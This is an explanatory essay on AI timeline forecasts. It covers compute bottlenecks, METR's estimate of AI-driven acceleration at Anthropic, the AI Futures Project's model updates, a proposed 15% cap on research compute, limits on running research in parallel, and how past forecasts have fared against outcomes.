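If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies R&D compute by K, progress rises by a factor of K, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. Labour then accounts for 44 percentage points of METR's 80%, and compute for the other 36. On this account, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of two to three takes only two to three times as much labour, rather than Cotra's four to nine times.

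Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, identifies the constant cost of additional compute as the post's weakest assumption. To add compute, a company must buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the acceleration. Tadepalli also shows why Anthropic should have bought more R&D compute, but doesn't measure how much it bought.

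*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Barlark adds that this covered compute for experiments, but also quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Both can be true if Anthropic keeps buying chips and its supply of compute grows with demand, because compute may then limit each researcher's work without slowing the company. METR's finding is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

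Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Software gains have to wait for a training run

The AI Futures Project's model also uses effective compute, but includes AI speeding up research. It projects how effective compute will grow and sets the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder will arrive.

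The forecasters first set the level using METR's time horizons. They disagreed about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rose, and the answer could greatly change the forecast. In August 2026 they added two alternative methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave quite similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues consider mildly encouraging.

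The August update also added a delay before software improvements take effect, because a better training method doesn't help users or researchers until a developer trains a model with it. The forecasters say this change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

A shortage of compute can slow an intelligence explosion even if AI can produce new ideas without experiments, because each improved model must first be trained. Suppose AI researchers discover in January how to triple the efficiency of training, and the next run takes three months. The improved model arrives in April, and until then the old model does the research. With half as many chips, the same run takes six months and the new model arrives in July.

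Forecasters can also use effective compute to measure such an explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to do this.

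### Capping research at 15% of compute

A deliberate cut in research compute would have a different effect from slower growth. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that an intelligence explosion would be delayed by a year if the share of compute developers use to improve AI capabilities were capped at 15% from January 2027. Developers would log their computing jobs, classify them by purpose and publish the totals, and independent auditors would check them.

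Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same delay:

1. In Larsen and Dean's example of a developer, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute.
2. A 15% cap leaves researchers with 15 ÷ 64, or 23%, of what they had. That is a 4.3-fold cut.
3. If the developer's total compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the capped amount returns to its old level after ln 4.3 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.05 years.
4. If progress depends on research compute, later milestones arrive about a year late.

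If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, recovery would take 19 months. In both cases the delay eventually stops growing, because research compute returns to its old growth rate from a lower starting point. But a lasting fall in the growth rate adds more delay with every further doubling that a milestone requires.

The delay would also grow gradually. Developers would keep the algorithms they already had, so a milestone a few months away might arrive less than a year late. If AI labour could replace some of the missing experiments, the delay would be even shorter.

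Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. One difficulty is classifying the work, because safety research can also make models more capable. They would count any such work towards the cap. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on a more lasting policy. Chips freed by the cap would be put to other uses. In another example, with capabilities work cut to 20%, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

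### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, automated researchers might not be able to divide up the work. For example, two teams might develop the same algorithm, which would produce only one useful result. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) criticises the usual growth models for assuming that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once.

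One obstacle is that some experiments must wait for the results of others. If a line of research needs ten three-week experiments, and each result determines what to try next, running them in order takes 30 weeks however many chips the developer has. The developer could instead run every possible follow-up in advance, but if each experiment has four possible outcomes, that would take about 350,000 experiments. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, whereas more chips of the same speed would mainly let the developer run more experiments at once.

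Coordination is the other obstacle. A million AI researchers have to choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model can share code and records instantly, which may make them much easier to coordinate than people. But they also tend to have the same biases, so many of them may pursue the same bad idea.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly these improve:

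- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more gradually.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell does not conclude that these limits will delay an explosion, and notes that AI could also speed up research by getting better at choosing what to investigate. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Varying the number of chips as well would show how much compute matters. If extra chips soon stopped helping,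 slower growth in compute would delay automated research by less than the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies. In that case, though, the research would also be slower than the usual growth models predict.

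## What do forecasters now expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027, for AI that can replace a leading company's researchers, to 2050, for AI that outperforms skilled professionals in every desk job. Much of the difference comes from the definitions, and the rest from disagreement about what will hold AI back. Few forecasters name perception as the main obstacle.

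### Automated coding and research by 2030

In August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project gave these dates for an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
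| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The three forecasters use the same model but trust it to different degrees. Lifland moved its dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and rests on the assumption that training data improve in step with algorithms. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

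Compute strongly influences these dates, but perception is not an input to the model. A shortage of captioned images could affect them only through Lifland's adjustment for data.

Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in the first-quarter update. In November all the group's forecasters revised their forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given this milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

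The change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the new date depends heavily on that one assessment of one company. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the doubling in pace. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, for which the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters published quickly and acknowledged possible errors in their modelling, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion.

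### Later dates from larger groups

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a developer will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must pass a long conversation test that includes images and sound, and assemble a model car from instructions. Forecasters therefore have to consider perception and physical skill as well as reasoning. In early 2026, Metaculus showed an estimate of August 2032, based on forecasts from about 1,800 people. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, reported in February that the forecast gave a 25% chance of an announcement by some point in 2027.

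According to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and covers AI, the Metaculus date had already slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, partly because of concern about compute. Much of the recent improvement had come from letting models reason for longer, and the world lacked the chips to extend that time another tenfold or hundredfold. The date also slipped because skills learned on mathematics and code did not carry over to messier tasks such as organising an event. New agents released in early 2026 then led many experts to move their forecasts earlier.

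A survey from April and May 2026 gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

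The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

These dates would be later if they included the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

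The limit on running costs probably adds little delay. A system that cost 50 times as much as human labour would qualify once its price fell tenfold, which would take 12 to 17 months if prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The requirement to excel in every desk job is much harder to meet. It covers graphic design and radiology, so a system that interprets images poorly would fail even if it reasoned very well.

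AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* gives perception more weight than most forecasts do. It applies the Hendrycks definition and names visual processing and continual learning as the main remaining challenges.

### The case for a longer wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. Erdil measured AI's economic importance by Nvidia's revenue, which would reach that level in seven to eight years at its long-run growth rate.

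Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. The forecast is very sensitive to how much. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 30%, Erdil's assumption | 26 years |
| 50%, which means steady yearly additions | 127 years |

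So far AI developers' revenue has not slowed this way. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A year later the total including xAI was $30.4 billion, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion. This is a weaker test of the argument than Nvidia's revenue would be, and 18 months of fast growth cannot rule out a later slowdown.

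Erdil also reasons from compute, expecting AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. Erdil suggests that AI will overtake human work in importance when its total computing power exceeds that of all human brains, and puts one brain at 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of an H100. By that measure, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 matched 20 million brains. Matching all 8 billion would take a 400-fold increase, which would come in mid-2032 if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, or in autumn 2038 if it grew 1.6-fold. Nobody knows the brain's true figure, and a value ten times higher would add two and a half years even at the faster rate.

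Erdil also gives some weight to multimodal ability, expecting tasks that involve images, long inputs and many steps to make AI slower and more expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that agents do. Erdil's argument also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development much without more chips and data. Erdil gave only a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for several months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. METR's figure for Anthropic, a twofold acceleration, is well below that.

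Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date for AGI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find quicker ways to test the drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

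This argument depends little on compute or perception. It could be right even if AGI arrived in 2027, because a company can have a capable system long before its customers reorganise around it. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt one step in the shortest forecasts. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

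### Two earlier warnings about scaling

In 2022, Lohn and Musser wrote *AI and Compute* for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012. They judged it almost certain that developers could not keep up this pace, because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models congested the connections between processors. They thought growth in compute might already have begun to slow.

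A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3-fold a year. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. At the earlier rate, it would have grown about 5,400-fold. Growth slowed, as predicted, but the warning was a poor guide to what followed. Investors paid for much larger runs, manufacturers supplied the chips, and engineers learned to link more of them together. Lohn and Musser also expected researchers to turn towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but the largest developers kept building general models.

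The 2022 warning was right that better algorithms would become more important. Cost and chip supply remain constraints, but anyone who took the warning as a date for the end of scaling would have been wrong by at least four years.

The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is harder to score. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding compute and data to current models would produce AGI. Two-thirds of respondents worked in universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

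Since then developers have added far more compute and have also changed how they use it, with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training for agents. The results have been much better than talk of diminishing returns suggested. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 94% by September 2026. These gains do not refute the view of the 76% of respondents, because the question was about reaching AGI by scaling existing methods. The question also specified no date, so a respondent in that group could still have expected a new method to produce AGI within five years.

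In the same survey (AAAI, 2025), 75% of those who answered questions on embodied AI agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Only 31% of respondents chose to answer that part, and they were probably more interested in robots than those who skipped it.

### How forecasts have scored since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

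The table combines some of Todd's examples with a survey of 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Forecast | Median prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 88% | 80.9% |
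| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The 421 forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks because they already expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 32% at the end of 2026. Todd attributes such errors mainly to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

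Not every forecast was too slow. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported a Metaculus estimate of January 2026 for a weaker form of general AI, but by February 2026 that estimate had moved to around 2027. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known aggressive forecast, presents a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

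This fits Todd's finding because *AI 2027* was far more aggressive than most forecasts. If the scenario put a milestone 20 months away and a typical forecaster put it 40 months away, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would reach it after about 27 months. That is later than the scenario predicted but still more than a year earlier than the forecaster expected. Even the scenario's creators had median dates later than 2027, which they chose because they considered it the single most likely year.

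Progress was also uneven. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But public concern about AI grew much less than the scenario implied. The November update put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. This result and the range of 70% to 90% can both be correct, because the range is based on a broader measure.

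### What a record on benchmarks can show

Forecasters who predict benchmark scores accurately can still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI split the 421 forecasters by whether they expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 or later, and the two groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. Someone can expect high scores and still expect AGI to be far off, as Erdil does, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

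A failed prediction weakens a forecast more when the forecast relied on it. Someone who expected AGI after 2050 because they thought AI would not be able to do hard mathematics until then now needs another reason. The mathematics results should matter much less to someone who expects a long wait for capable robots or for companies to reorganise.

These scores are also weak evidence about perception, since most of the tests cover mathematics and code. OSWorld is a partial exception, because its agents use ordinary computer programs and often have to interpret pictures of the screen. The 421 forecasters predicted a score of 60% for the end of 2025, and the best agent reached 72.6%. This is only one test of fairly simple tasks, but the result doesn't suggest that forecasters had overlooked an obstacle in visual perception.

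Revenue is a better guide to whether people find AI useful, and even these bullish forecasters underestimated it by nearly half. But it cannot show whether AI can do research without people. Repeating the test in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers would be more informative for the forecasts of 2027, because it would show whether newer agents can write papers that experts accept.
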